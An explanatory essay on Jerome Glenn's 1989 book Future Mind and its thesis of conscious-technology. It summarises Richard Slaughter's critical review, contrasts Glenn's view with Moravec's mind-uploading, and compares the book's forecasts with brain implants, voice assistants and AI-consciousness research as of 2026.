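# Jerome Glenn's 1989 book Future Mind and the idea of conscious-technology

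## The book, its author and the debate about AI in 1989

*Future Mind: Artificial Intelligence* is a 1989 book by the American futurist Jerome C. Glenn. Glenn argues that people are merging with technology while their built surroundings become intelligent, and that these two trends lead to what he calls conscious-technology, a civilization in which most people and their intelligent technology form one interrelated whole. This summary follows a review by Richard Slaughter, a futures scholar then at the University of Melbourne, who wrote it in July 1989. The review appeared in the journal *Futures* in 1990 and is now online at Foresight International. Slaughter adds that, in Glenn's view, the change depends on joining two types of person: the mystic, concerned with consciousness and meaning, and the technocrat, concerned with building and managing technology. This explains the book's subtitle,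 *Merging the Mystical and the Technological in the 21st Century*.

Acropolis Books of Washington, D.C., published *Future Mind* in June 1989. Open Library lists it at 307 pages. Glenn's later biographies date the book "1989 & 1994", which suggests a second printing or edition. According to its Goodreads entry, the book covers cyborgs, genetic engineering, national defense, economic development and education. A cyborg is a person whose body or mind works partly through built-in technology, so a patient with a pacemaker is arguably one already. The *Jerome Glenn* page of the online library organism.earth lists the Jarvik artificial heart, the Utah arm (a powered prosthesis) and the Triad hip among the book's medical examples.

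Few people have written about *Future Mind*. Goodreads shows four ratings and no written reviews, and the bookseller Booktopia cannot supply the book. An account of its contents therefore has to rely on Slaughter's review, which cites six of the 307 pages, on short catalog summaries, and on the articles Glenn published between 1986 and 1990. Slaughter disliked the book and may have chosen unflattering quotations, but the review lists the parts of conscious-technology from pages 6 and 7 in fairly neutral words. Glenn restated the idea in a short, clear article for the World Economic Forum, *What is the age of conscious-technology?* (2015). The article shows what Glenn thought twenty-six years after the book came out, so it can't be treated as a summary of the book.

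### Glenn's work before 1989

Glenn worked in futures studies, which examines possible, probable and preferable futures. The field grew out of American military planning after the Second World War. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Has Futurism Failed?*, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an institute that advised the US military, first described possible futures to confront planners with the outcomes of their decisions. In 1964 two of them, Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, introduced the Delphi technique, which carefully combines the conclusions of a large group of experts into a forecast. Some RAND staff then left because they believed such methods could serve society more broadly.

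Glenn came to the field from philosophy and teaching. *Jerome C. Glenn*, the official biography from The Millennium Project, a research organization Glenn later co-founded, lists a bachelor's degree in philosophy, a master's in teaching social science with a specialty called "Futuristics", and doctoral work in futures research. As a student in 1971 or 1972 (accounts differ), Glenn invented the futures wheel, a brainstorming diagram with a single change written at its center. The direct consequences go in a ring around it and later consequences in further rings, with lines linking causes to effects. Glenn brought the same habit of thought to the book, where Slaughter noticed a preference for circular graphics and metaphors.

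The book's odd mix of subjects largely matches Glenn's career. He had worked on future-oriented education, on small-business development in poorer countries as deputy director of Partnership for Productivity International, and, according to the biography, on the SALT II arms treaty. A decade before *Future Mind*, he was also writing about spaceflight and about people who had moved somewhere remote to live differently. An older version of The Millennium Project's *Jerome C. Glenn* lists *Space Trek: The Endless Migration*, which he co-wrote in 1978, and *Linking the Future: Findhorn, Auroville, Arcosanti* (1979). Findhorn and Auroville are spiritual communities in Scotland and southern India, and Arcosanti is an architect's experimental town in Arizona.

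Glenn's most relevant job was in computer networks. In 1983 he founded CARINET, which the Millennium Project calls a pioneer computer network for the developing world. The World Academy of Art and Science, in *Jerome Glenn*, also credits him with a major part in bringing packet switching to 29 developing countries in the mid-1980s. Glenn leads the Millennium Project and is a fellow of the Academy, so these claims are close to self-description. Packet switching breaks a message into short labeled pieces, sends each by the best available route and reassembles them at the far end. This lets many users share one line, and their charges depend more on the amount of data than on time or distance.

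Such work was unusual in the early 1980s. *The Origins of CGNET*, from a history of a similar network for agricultural research centers, describes a workshop that Canada's International Development Research Centre held in 1981, when developing countries had only isolated pockets of computer-based communication. The research centers began a pilot with seven sites in October 1983, the year CARINET was founded. The pilot logged about ten hours of use in January 1984, and by May 1985 use had reached 140 hours a month. When Glenn wrote about people and machines growing together, he had already spent years on the practical work of connecting people through computers, at a time when most readers had never sent an email.

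### From essay to book

Glenn (1986) set out the idea three years before the book, in *Conscious Technology: A Candidate World View*, an essay in the Winter 1986 issue of *Futures Research Quarterly*. According to organism.earth's summary, the essay argued that technology was both augmenting people and taking on characteristics they associate with consciousness, citing artificial intelligence, cybernetics and biotechnology as signs of the trend. It also proposed that policymakers could use the world view as a criterion for judging new technologies and guiding their development. This explains the word "candidate" in the title, since Glenn was offering an outlook for adoption as well as a forecast.

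One sentence in the essay reads, "Our whole environment will seem to change from dumb matter to conscious partners." The word "seem" matters because a house can seem conscious to the people living in it without having any experience of its own. In Slaughter's paraphrase of the book's list, the built environment "becomes a conscious partner". It is not clear from the review whether Glenn or the reviewer left out "seem".

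Glenn used the image again in 1989, in a two-page piece for the *Bulletin of Science, Technology and Society*, "What was dumb matter to our parents will become Conscious Technology to our children". The same journal reprinted the 1986 essay the following year; it ran to three pages, according to the PhilArchive entry for *Conscious Technology* (1990). The short version of the thesis therefore appeared both before and after the book, in journals read mainly by futurists and by scholars of technology and society.

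### Artificial intelligence in the late 1980s

In 1989 the phrase "artificial intelligence" usually meant programs that reasoned with hand-written rules. These were sold as expert systems. To build one, programmers interviewed a specialist, such as a doctor, and wrote down what the specialist knew as a long list of rules like "if the patient has these symptoms, suspect this infection". The computer then combined the rules to reach a diagnosis. It did not learn from the cases it handled, so someone had to add any new rules by hand.

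In *After Life*, Hans Moravec (1989), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, wrote that programs of this type had proved geometry theorems, played chess and diagnosed illnesses about as well as trained people, but had no real knowledge of their subjects and so no common sense. A medical program given the symptoms of a broken car would probably prescribe an antibiotic. Artificial neural networks, the ancestors of today's leading systems, looked even weaker. Moravec thought they were best at simple learning of the kind that slugs can do.

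Hardware was a large part of the trouble, and Moravec estimated the shortfall. The retina, the best understood large piece of the human nervous system, sends out about a million signals ten times a second. A computer vision program needed at least 100 instructions to produce one such signal, so matching the retina took about a billion instructions per second, roughly the speed of the Cray 2, the fastest commercial supercomputer. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. As a compromise, Moravec multiplied the retina's figure by 10,000 to get 10 trillion instructions per second for a whole brain, the combined speed of 10,000 Cray 2s or a million desktop computers. Nearly all research in AI and robotics ran on computers that Moravec rated as about equal to an insect's nervous system.

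The cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years. Moravec concluded from this that a supercomputer would match the brain in "a little over twenty years" (closer to twenty-seven at that rate) and a personal computer in forty. The estimate depends heavily on the compromise factor. Scaling up by the number of neurons alone would cut the computing power needed to a tenth, and scaling up by volume alone would raise it tenfold. Readers could still check the argument, which put machines of human ability within the lifetime of many people then alive.

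Speech recognition, which organism.earth lists among the examples in *Future Mind*, was similarly modest. Most products recognized a limited vocabulary and required the speaker to pause between words. Even Moravec, an optimist, imagined a future household robot that would respond to "good" and "bad", so that an owner could scold it for vacuuming in an occupied room.

Glenn's claim that bodies were taking in technology described something already under way. Surgeons were fitting artificial joints and had implanted artificial hearts, and the open question was how far this would go. The other half of his thesis, about surroundings, was much bolder and had much less evidence to support it. Readers had to assume decades of progress, in a field that had often disappointed its supporters, to get from an expert system that could not tell a car from a patient to a building that acts as a "conscious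 partner".

Other writers were equally confident, and some gave dates. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998 and that an information network would link tens of millions of people, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*. The chess prediction came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. The thesis of conscious-technology, as Slaughter and the summaries report it, is harder to judge right or wrong than a forecast of that kind, because it gives only a direction and a century.

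### Merging or replacing

The idea of joining minds to machines was not new either. Cartwright (1983), writing in the *McGill Journal of Education*, had forecast a "symbionic mind", a human brain amplified by technology, based on developments in psychology and medicine. The journal's introduction to the article put the arrival of such minds about twenty years away. Moravec's book *Mind Children: The Future of Robot and Human Intelligence*, which Harvard University Press published in October 1988, made a more drastic proposal, and this set the terms of the debate when *Future Mind* came out. *After Life* is adapted from Moravec's book. The *New Yorker* reviewed *Mind Children* in January 1989, and Leithauser (1989), in *No Loyalty to DNA*, took its message to be that new forms of life were about to branch off from the old ones and grow as complex as people.

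Like Glenn, Moravec started from the fact that artificial organs were keeping people alive and would in time be better than the originals. But he thought a person who only replaced organs would soon fall behind. Genetic engineering would still leave a body made of protein and a brain made of neurons, which switch fewer than a thousand times a second, so even a perfected human would be "a second-rate kind of robot". Moving the brain into a robot body would not help enough either, because it would keep what Moravec called "our biggest handicap", the brain's fixed intelligence, so he concluded that the mind had to leave the brain.

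*After Life* describes an operation in which the patient stays awake while a robot surgeon scans the top few millimeters of brain and writes a program that imitates them. The patient can press a button to switch between the living tissue and the simulation and check that nothing feels different. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon connects the simulation permanently, removes the tissue it replaces and moves down to the next layer. At the end the skull is empty, the old body dies and the program wakes up in a new one. From then on the person can think a thousand times faster, keep backup copies and exchange memories with others.

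Glenn's scheme doesn't require anyone to die on the operating table. The final condition on Slaughter's list still includes both people and intelligent technology, and only how closely they are bound together changes. Glenn did expect machines to imitate minds. In a passage Slaughter quotes from page 2, electronics takes the best of human consciousness, simulates it in programs and makes it "part of our environment". Glenn would put the simulation into the walls and tools around a living person, whereas Moravec would have it replace that person.

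The contrast is less complete than it sounds. Moravec wanted a way for people to share in the future of intelligent machines, and his account also ends in a kind of union, with minds exchanging memories until individual identity loses its present meaning. His "replacement" is of the body and the brain, and he believed that the person would survive it. The proposal depends on that belief, because if a running simulation of someone is not that person, the operation kills the patient and creates a successor. A cyborg who keeps a working brain does not face this problem, or at least not all at once.

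The debate was public by the summer of 1989, when Glenn's book appeared. Whole Earth Review (1989), an American magazine with roots in the counterculture, gave much of its summer issue to a special section on "the obsolete body". The section opened with essays, including one by Moravec on humans "evolving into robots" and another by the performance artist Stelarc on redesigning the body. A forum then asked "Is the Body Obsolete?" Its contributors included the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the novelists William Burroughs and Kathy Acker, and Starhawk, a writer on pagan spirituality. Glenn was not among them, although he had as good a claim as almost anyone in 1989 to be writing for both mystics and engineers.

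One writer in the issue took a position between the two camps. The writer was happy to use technology that augments the body, such as a computer or a backpack, but did not see it "as replacing the body" and asked why anyone would want that. Glenn also welcomes augmentation but goes much further, to built-in devices and surroundings that respond to people. His position is still open to Moravec's objection that if machines keep getting faster and the brain does not, the human half of the partnership will contribute less and less.

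## How conscious-technology is supposed to work, and the main criticism of it

How much Moravec's objection matters depends on what conscious-technology is, and Glenn used the term for six different things. Slaughter lists them, from pages 6 and 7 of the book, in a note to his review at Foresight International. The term can mean the merger of the human body with technology, the built environment becoming a conscious partner, or a "dynamic relation" between technical advances and the growth of consciousness. It can also mean the merger of the mystic's attitude with the technocrat's methods of organization, a way of viewing things, or the condition of a civilization in which most people and intelligent technology form an interrelated whole.

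The changes to bodies and buildings are forecasts, and events could prove them wrong. The "dynamic relation" is a claim about causes, which is much harder to test because there is no agreed measure of a society's consciousness. The merger of mystic and technocrat is a recommendation. In his 2015 article for the World Economic Forum, Glenn writes that the two "should merge" to improve the quality of the new age, which implies that the age could arrive without the merger. Glenn also recommends the way of viewing things. Only the last item is a definition. It sets the threshold at a majority of people but gives no test for "interrelated", so it is unclear whether a country where most adults carry smartphones would come close to qualifying or already qualifies.

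Because all six share one name, a rise in the number of medical implants can look like evidence for all of them, including the parts about consciousness, and the outlook survives even if a forecast fails. The shared name also makes it unclear how much choice people have. According to organism.earth, the book's unifying theme is an "inescapable" blending of enhanced humans and AI, yet Glenn had proposed in 1986 that policymakers use the idea to judge new technologies. The two positions are compatible if the blending is inevitable but people can still influence how well it turns out. Glenn argued roughly this in 2015, when he wrote that the conscious-technology age was coming and that people still had time to shape its effects.

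### How two trends become one system

The clearest accounts of the process, both later than the book, are the 2015 article and an entry in *The Global Brain FAQ*, Principia Cybernetica Web's guide to the idea that people and computers are forming a planetary intelligence. The entry summarizes the thesis of *Future Mind*, and the compiler thanks Glenn for contributing material, so the summary is probably close to how Glenn wanted the thesis stated. Some of its examples, such as wearable computers, may not date from 1989.

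People become partly machine as technology shrinks enough for them to wear it and then implant it. They add physical and mental abilities much as they now install hardware and software on a computer. The FAQ entry counts drugs among these technologies. Eventually brains connect directly to information networks and to artificial intelligence. Meanwhile, people put chips, sensors and AI into the objects around them, which makes machines more like people. In 2015, Glenn gave the example of voice commands that control heating, lighting or music at home.

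The two trends merge when it becomes hard to tell them apart. Another entry in the Principia Cybernetica Web list, about the global brain in general, has a good example, in which someone turns on the heating just by thinking about it, so that the house is warm when they get home. The implant that picks up the thought belongs to the trend in bodies, and the heating system belongs to the trend in surroundings. For the person it is a single act, with no obvious point where wanting to be warm ends and the heating system starts to act. Consciousness and its technical support have then become what the summary calls "a continuous system".

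After that, a feedback loop is supposed to begin. The continuous system cuts the time and effort needed to get from a thought to a connection to an objective insight. This leads to greater intelligence and awareness, or what mystics call "enlightenment". Presumably more aware people then build better technology, which raises awareness again, although neither account describes this second half of the loop.

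This step is the weakest because a feedback loop amplifies whatever goes into it, and a person who can act on any thought immediately can also act on stupid or cruel ones. Glenn knew this by 2015, when he warned that augmented individuals might build weapons of mass destruction. Something therefore has to steer the loop toward enlightenment, and Glenn gives that job to the mystic.

### The mystic, the technocrat and the city

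Glenn writes in the 2015 article that all cultures have both mystics and technocrats, but that the two groups tend to live apart and to be prejudiced against each other. He wants to combine the mystics' attitudes with the technocrats' approaches. The mystics would supply a sense of what technology is for, and the technocrats would know how to make it work.

Glenn's example is a city. One can think of it as a machine that provides electricity, water, shelter, transportation and income, or as a set of human minds that are "spiritually evolving" and exciting one another's consciousness. Glenn says both views are necessary, because without technocratic management the infrastructure would fail, and without the spiritual element the city would be boring to live in. He compares the city to a musician who feels his consciousness merge with the music and the instrument during a great performance.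 A future city, or a whole civilization, might "perform" in the same way, he suggests.

Suppose a city is planning a tram line. A technocrat would ask how many passengers it can carry and what it costs per mile. Someone with the mystic's attitude would ask whom it will bring together and whether people will be glad to live along it. A good planner asks both kinds of question. The example works well as planning advice but does little to support the forecasts, because nothing in it depends on implants or AI, and a planner in 1889 could have followed the same advice. Glenn also doesn't say what should happen when the two views conflict, such as when the cheapest housing is also the dreariest.

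Glenn also argues that civilizations need a "perceptual glue" to hold them together, which religious myths or stories about national origins have provided in the past. The idea of a feedback loop between consciousness and technology could be the glue for a new global civilization. As a shared story, conscious-technology could unite people even if the loop turned out not to exist.

### The table of four ages

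In slides for later talks, Glenn puts conscious-technology at the end of a sequence of four ages:

| Age | Product | Power | Wealth | Place | War | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agricultural | Food and resources | Religion | Land | Earth and resources | Location | Cyclical |
| Industrial | Machines | Nation-state | Capital | Factory | Resources | Linear |
| Information | Information and services | Corporation | Access | Office | Perception | Flexible |
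| Conscious-technology | Linkage | Individual | Being | Motion | Identity | Invented |

The columns seem to cover people's main products, who holds power, what counts as wealth, where work happens, what wars are about and how people experience time. In the time column, a farmer's year repeats with the seasons, a factory shift runs forward by the clock, and an office worker with a computer can shift some hours. In the last age, people would presumably set their own schedules. In the war column, armies fight first over territory and then over resources, while later conflicts are over beliefs and finally identity.

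This is a very rough history. Kings as well as priests held power in farming societies, and corporations have not displaced the nation-state. The bottom row is also much vaguer than the others, because "linkage" and "being" could fit almost any outcome, while anyone can check whether a society makes its living from machines.

There is no good evidence that the table was in the 1989 book. Neither Slaughter nor the catalog summaries mention a sequence of ages. According to a short biography published with a 2014 interview on the podcast Singularity Weblog, Glenn wrote about information warfare in *Future Mind*. That fits the table's entry for what people fight over in the information age, "perception", but it supports only one of twenty-four cells, so the table is best treated as later work.

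### Slaughter's four layers

Slaughter reviewed *Future Mind* together with Willis Harman's *Global Mind Change* (1988), a book about how shifts in basic assumptions change societies. He judged both by sorting writing about the future into four layers. Pop futurism, the most superficial, takes existing social relations as given and assumes that science and technology will largely make the future. Problem-focused work looks for solutions to problems such as pollution within the usual worldview. Critical work compares the assumptions and traditions of different cultures. The deepest layer, which Slaughter calls "epistemological" because it concerns ways of knowing, traces problems back to worldviews. On pollution, a problem-focused writer might compare smokestack filters, while a writer at the deepest layer might ask why people came to see nature as a store of raw materials.

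Slaughter placed Harman's book in the deepest layer and Glenn's "squarely" in pop futurism. The label partly fits, because technology drives most of Glenn's argument and he describes a city without saying who owns the power station or sets the rents. But Glenn also offers a "candidate world view," so he is at least trying to work on worldviews.

Slaughter has no doubt that mysticism and technology can be reconciled, and he calls the fusion of mystic and technocrat "OK as far as it goes". He also grants that Glenn saw the need to get past the split in futures studies between people who want to build the future externally and people who want to transform it from within, but complains that Glenn did not manage to do so.

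### How well the charges hold up

Slaughter's first complaint is about the book's sources. It refers to Obi-Wan Kenobi from *Star Wars* and to Timothy Leary, the promoter of psychedelic drugs, but according to Slaughter it ignores Hermann Hesse's *Siddhartha*, Aldous Huxley and the consciousness theorist Ken Wilber. Some of this is a matter of taste, since *Siddhartha* is also fiction and Slaughter relies on Wilber throughout the review. Glenn had also published a book about the spiritual communities of Findhorn and Auroville ten years earlier, so he had paid some attention to how people practice spiritual life.

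Slaughter's broader criticism is that Glenn had more enthusiasm for technology than understanding of what "mystic" might mean, and the 2015 article does not answer it. The article describes mystics as people interested in consciousness and the meaning of life, but names no tradition or practice. This omission matters most for the word "enlightenment". Heylighen (2011), in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, describes many mystical traditions as aiming at a state in which the individual loses a separate self and merges with humanity or even the world. Getting from a thought to an insight more quickly is useful, but it could leave a person just as self-absorbed as before.

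Slaughter also objects to the passage on page 2 in which electronics simulates the best of human consciousness. He asks what happened to the debate about AI and the controversy over brain and mind. Lombardo sets out the central dispute in *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*. Alan Turing proposed a test in which a person exchanges typed messages with a human and a computer. If the person can't reliably tell them apart, Turing would say that the computer thinks. Critics reply that imitating a thinker's answers doesn't show that the computer is consciously thinking. Lombardo then imagines a machine that looks human, discusses its inner life face to face and seems as vividly present as anyone else, and asks whether people would still be justified in denying that it was conscious.

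Glenn doesn't need to settle this if "simulate" only means that programs reproduce human abilities, and in 2015 he kept the cautious "seem" of his 1986 essay. Built environments "seem conscious", and chips give objects "the impression of consciousness". The musician also fits this reading, because the player feels a merger and nobody thinks the violin does. So the World Economic Forum article does answer Slaughter on this charge, but the word "conscious" now describes people themselves and only how machines appear to them.

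Slaughter's most serious charge is that Glenn professes to admire the social system of ancient Egypt for its "coherence" and "fails to notice the lure of totalitarianism". The historian Lewis Mumford called a dehumanized social system of this kind a "megamachine", and thought it was fully present in the age of the pyramids. Slaughter quotes only one word from Glenn and gives no page number, so it is hard to know how much Glenn admired it. Glenn could have admired the system's coherence without approving of how Egypt was ruled.

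Still, Glenn's later writing makes the charge more plausible. "Perceptual glue" means the same thing as coherence, and rulers have often used religious and national myths to keep people obedient. Glenn does not discuss who would choose the new story, or what would happen to people who rejected it. In 2015 he did ask whether networked minds could be hacked and manipulated, so he had noticed the danger of control by then. Yet he lists easier crime detection among the benefits of the new civilization and does not mention surveillance.

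Heylighen traces the same objection through the long history of theories that treat society as a living body. The Roman consul Menenius Agrippa calmed the plebeians by telling them that the hands should not rebel against the other organs, because the whole body would die. Marxists reject such theories for defending the ruling class, and free-market economists reject them for subordinating individuals to the collective. Heylighen thinks a more "organic" society would increase freedom and diversity. That may be right, but it needs an argument, and the only support in Glenn's table is the word "individual" in the column for power.

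Slaughter also disputes Glenn's rejection of hierarchical "levels". Glenn thinks they cause prejudice, and Slaughter replies that this confuses "higher" with "better". He cites J. T. Fraser, a scholar of time, who argued that there are several kinds of time, each belonging to a different level of complexity, and that new qualities emerge as simple systems develop into complex ones. For example, a living cell can reproduce and the molecules in it can't, but that doesn't make the molecules inferior. Slaughter's logic is sound, and it weakens Glenn's position, because a civilization with more awareness than its separate parts looks very much like a new level. The 2015 article speaks of a "continuum" and doesn't address the question. But Glenn's worry is understandable, because Slaughter himself uses his four layers, which are supposed to describe kinds of writing, to rank one book far above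 another.

Slaughter's last major charge is that Glenn "does not have a method". Taken literally, this is unfair, since Glenn invented the futures wheel, and Slaughter himself complains that Glenn has made a "prison" of it. But the wheel starts from an assumed change, so it can't show whether or how fast the change will happen, as a forecast of conscious-technology must. In 2015 Glenn recommended exploring scenarios for the future of AI, which is a reasonable way to prepare. Unlike Moravec, who had given rates of progress for computers, Glenn still gave none for his two trends, and he named no result that would count against them.

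Some of Slaughter's smaller complaints are weaker. He answers Glenn's statement that "we are becoming cyborgs" (page 103) only by saying that he doesn't know about that, which isn't an argument. His objection to page 199, where Glenn blames the Soviet Politburo for threatening to doom the world to power politics, is stronger. Slaughter points out that glasnost, the policy of openness, was a Soviet initiative, and that the Americans had built the stealth bomber.

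### Inner change or outer change

Slaughter was not a neutral judge, because he belonged to a school of futures studies that looks first for change in worldviews. He praises Harman for treating consciousness as a cause in its own right. A reviewer of Slaughter's 1999 book, in Foresight International's *Futures for the Third Millennium*, credits it with a "telling critique" of the field's Modernist paradigm. *Future Mind*, with its artificial hearts and talking machines, was close to what this school argued against.

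In Glenn's loop, technology and consciousness advance each other, so it shouldn't matter much which one starts the process. Slaughter thinks it matters a great deal. He argues that people will not reach a balance between mysticism and technology "if technology leads", because technological systems already have the power to define a culture, including what it counts as progress. In that case, mystics would only be endorsing decisions that engineers and investors had already made. This objection is stronger than most of the specific charges, and Glenn's later remark that attitudes and approaches "should merge" does not answer it. As an alternative, Slaughter asserts that new ways of knowing create new realities, but in the review he offers little evidence that inner change has ever redirected an industry.

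### Other readers of the book

Slaughter's is the only full review of *Future Mind* found, and scholars have made little use of the book. PhilArchive records no citations of the 1990 reprint of Glenn's essay. The little academic use comes from research on the global brain. Heylighen's 2011 article discusses the book in a passage that closely resembles the entry on the Principia Cybernetica Web, so the two are little more than one account. organism.earth also lists a later piece by Heylighen and Marta Lenartowicz that mentions Glenn but may not mention the book.

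Heylighen's one paragraph on Glenn is friendlier than anything in Slaughter. He names two influences on Glenn, Leary, an advocate of expanded consciousness, and the technology forecaster "Herbert" Kahn. He evidently means Herman Kahn, who was on the board of a consulting firm that Glenn helped to found in 1975. Heylighen sorts theories of the global brain into three groups, which see it as a social organism, a universal store of knowledge, or an emerging higher level of consciousness. He puts Glenn in the third group, with the Jesuit paleontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin and the British writer Peter Russell.

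Heylighen finds this group's ideas attractive but asks "precisely how and why will a new level of organization emerge?" He mainly criticizes the argument that a world of almost 10 billion people will start to act like a brain because a brain has 10 billion neurons. He notes that the accepted figure for neurons is now nearer 100 billion. Glenn's case does not depend on this count, and he does offer a mechanism, the shorter path from thought to insight. That mechanism could explain why individual people become quicker and better informed, but not why billions of them would form one interrelated whole, since they could just as well become quicker rivals.

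## What the book forecast, compared with 2026

It is still an open question whether billions of people will form one interrelated whole, but events have tested several of the smaller forecasts beneath that one. Glenn gave almost no dates. The book's subtitle places the merger "in the 21st century", which has seventy-four years left. The title of Glenn's 1989 article gives the tightest deadline, with the dumb matter of "our parents" becoming conscious technology to "our children". Glenn was 43 when the book came out, and his generation's children are now mostly middle-aged, so on that wording the change should be plain to see.

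The book also covers genetic engineering, economic development and education, but the Goodreads entry for *Future mind* contains no predictions about them to compare with 2026.

### People as cyborgs

"We are becoming cyborgs," Glenn writes on page 103, a line Slaughter quotes in the review at Foresight International. His evidence was medical devices, and the summary at organism.earth lists the Jarvik heart, the Utah arm and the Triad hip among them.

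The artificial heart was the most famous of these devices and the least successful. In December 1982 surgeons at the University of Utah implanted a Jarvik-7 in Barney Clark, a retired dentist, who lived for 112 days connected by hoses to an air compressor. In January 1990, seven months after the book appeared, the US Food and Drug Administration withdrew its approval of the device. The Utah arm was more successful. Electrodes in its socket detect electrical signals from the muscles that remain above the amputation, and those signals control motors, so the wearer can bend the elbow by tensing a muscle. Hip replacement was already routine surgery, but an artificial hip contains no electronics and the wearer doesn't control it. Of the three devices, only the arm resembles the link between person and machine that Glenn's argument depends on.

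A fair test of the forecast has to separate repair from enhancement. An implant that lets a deaf person hear restores an ability most people have. Glenn's civilization depends on healthy people accepting built-in technology because they want abilities nobody is born with.

Glenn was right about repair. By 2022 surgeons had fitted more than a million cochlear implants, which turn sound into electrical pulses and send them to the auditory nerve. Brain-computer interfaces read signals from the brain itself. Neuralink first implanted its device in a person in January 2024. The device has about a thousand electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement. Software learns which patterns of brain activity match which intended movements, so a paralyzed person can steer a cursor by trying to move a hand. Neuralink reported 12 users in September 2025 and 21 trial participants in January 2026.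 In a separate trial at the University of California, Davis, reported in 2024, an implant turned the attempted speech of a man with motor neuron disease into text with up to 97% accuracy.

These results would have surprised most readers in 1989, but the trials involve only dozens of people, recruited because they have paralysis or severe illness. There is little evidence on enhancing healthy people, and some of it is discouraging. In 2014 Phil Kennedy, a neurologist who had pioneered brain implants, paid a surgeon in Belize to put electrodes into his own healthy brain. He temporarily lost the ability to speak, and surgeons later removed most of the hardware.

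The risk of infection or bleeding from brain surgery explains the gap between repair and enhancement. Someone who can't move or speak may well accept that risk, but a healthy person who can already look things up on a phone has much less reason to. Any forecast of mass enhancement has to explain why this will change, and neither page 103 nor the medical examples do. In 2015 the World Economic Forum published a prediction of "genius-level capabilities" arriving "in the coming decades", but that prediction came after the book and its time frame hasn't passed yet.

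### Surroundings as conscious partners

Glenn's 1986 sentence about dumb matter that "will seem to change" into conscious partners is the boldest of the early forecasts and has held up best, but the evidence for it was poor. The organism.earth summary cites speech recognition, but even a perfect speech recognizer in 1989 would only have turned what the owner of a talking house said into text, without processing its meaning.

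Ordinary people can now talk to the devices around them about more or less anything and get sensible help, as the forecast required. Large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, supplied the understanding that speech recognition lacked. Amazon said in February 2025 that more than 600 million devices were running its voice assistant, Alexa. OpenAI counted 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025, and the use of such assistants has grown since. AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps with little supervision, fit the word "partner" even better. An agent can build a small piece of working software while the person who asked for it is away.

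The word "seem" in the 1986 wording has also held up. Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models*, asked 300 Americans whether ChatGPT could have experiences, and about two thirds thought it had at least some capacity for them. This is evidence about people's beliefs rather than about ChatGPT itself, which is the kind of evidence the word "seem" calls for.

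The forecast was less accurate about where the intelligence would be. When someone asks a smart speaker to dim the lamp, a chip in the speaker detects the wake word, and the speaker typically sends a recording to a data center. Programs there interpret the request and send a command back to the lamp, which only adjusts its brightness. If the internet connection fails, much of the room loses its intelligence. Most of what surrounds people, such as walls, roads and furniture, still has none. Whoever runs the data center also decides what the assistant will do, so it serves their interests as well as the user's.

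Others had foreseen this future long before Glenn. Slaughter complains that E. M. Forster had understood and rejected it in *The Machine Stops*, a 1909 story written to counter the technocratic assumptions in H. G. Wells's early work. Forster's characters live alone in underground rooms where a machine supplies food, music and conversation at the press of a button, and they die when it breaks down. Glenn still deserves credit for holding to the forecast when the available products could barely transcribe dictation.

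### Consciousness in computer programs

In a passage on page 2 that Slaughter quotes, Glenn expects engineers to copy the best of human consciousness, "simulate it in computer programs" and build the result into people's surroundings. He may well have been thinking of the expert systems of the day. Whether the forecast came true depends on what "simulate" means.

If the forecast means reproducing what conscious people can do, it has succeeded, and more fully than the technology of 1989 gave reason to expect. AI systems now write working software, hold long conversations and prove theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. The method also loosely fits Glenn's description, because a language model begins by learning to predict text that people wrote. The word "best" does not fit, because that text also includes spite, error and propaganda, and developers do a great deal of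 further training to keep the worst of it out of the model's answers.

If "simulate" means creating a program that has experiences, nobody knows. Researchers were studying the question well before today's chatbots. *Technology and Consciousness* (Rushby and Sanchez, 2022) reports on eight workshops held in the summer of 2017 to assess whether machines could be conscious. The participants discussed theories of consciousness, ways to detect and measure it, attempts to build conscious machines, and how to control such machines if they emerged. By "conscious technology" they meant technology that is itself conscious. Glenn's term is broader and covers people and machines together, so progress on one would not automatically be progress on the other.

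One current approach is to check AI systems for features that scientific theories of human consciousness treat as important, such as a shared workspace that makes information available to many specialized processes at once. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) did this in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*. They judged that no system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that had the features. The approach assumes that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. Seth (2025), in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism*, disagrees and argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive, with a body that has to keep itself going. On that view, a program could match every human ability and still experience nothing.

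Experiments have made the question a little easier to study. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, described one in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). Lindsey identified the pattern of internal activity that a model shows for a particular concept, added that pattern while the model was doing something else, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. The best model detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. It could not have got the answer from the text in front of it, so this is more than imitation of human talk. But detecting an injected concept is a functional ability, and Lindsey does not claim that it shows experience.

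So the forecast on page 2 was right about intelligent behavior, but whether it was right about consciousness is still undecided. Slaughter's complaint that Glenn skipped the controversy over brain and mind still stands, because thirty-seven years of progress on intelligent behavior have not settled that controversy.

### The Soviet Politburo

The book's clearest miss is in its section on defense. Glenn writes on page 199, as quoted by Slaughter, that the Politburo, the ruling committee of the Soviet Communist Party, threatens to "doom the world to power politics and brinkmanship". This is not quite a prediction, and the quoted words give no duration. But "doom" suggests a long future, and the Politburo did not last long enough to bring that future about.

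Future Mind did not foresee the Soviet collapse. The Berlin Wall fell five months after the book was published, and the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, after the Politburo had ceased to exist. Glenn had some evidence for his view in June 1989, since the Soviet Union still had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. But it had also signed a treaty in 1987 to eliminate its intermediate-range missiles, withdrawn its last troops from Afghanistan in February 1989 and held contested elections that March. Glenn's mistake was a common one, since few Western experts foresaw the collapse.

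Page 199 is the best evidence for Slaughter's label of "pop futurism". Glenn could imagine buildings becoming partners within a generation, but apparently not that the Soviet Union might dissolve in less than three years.

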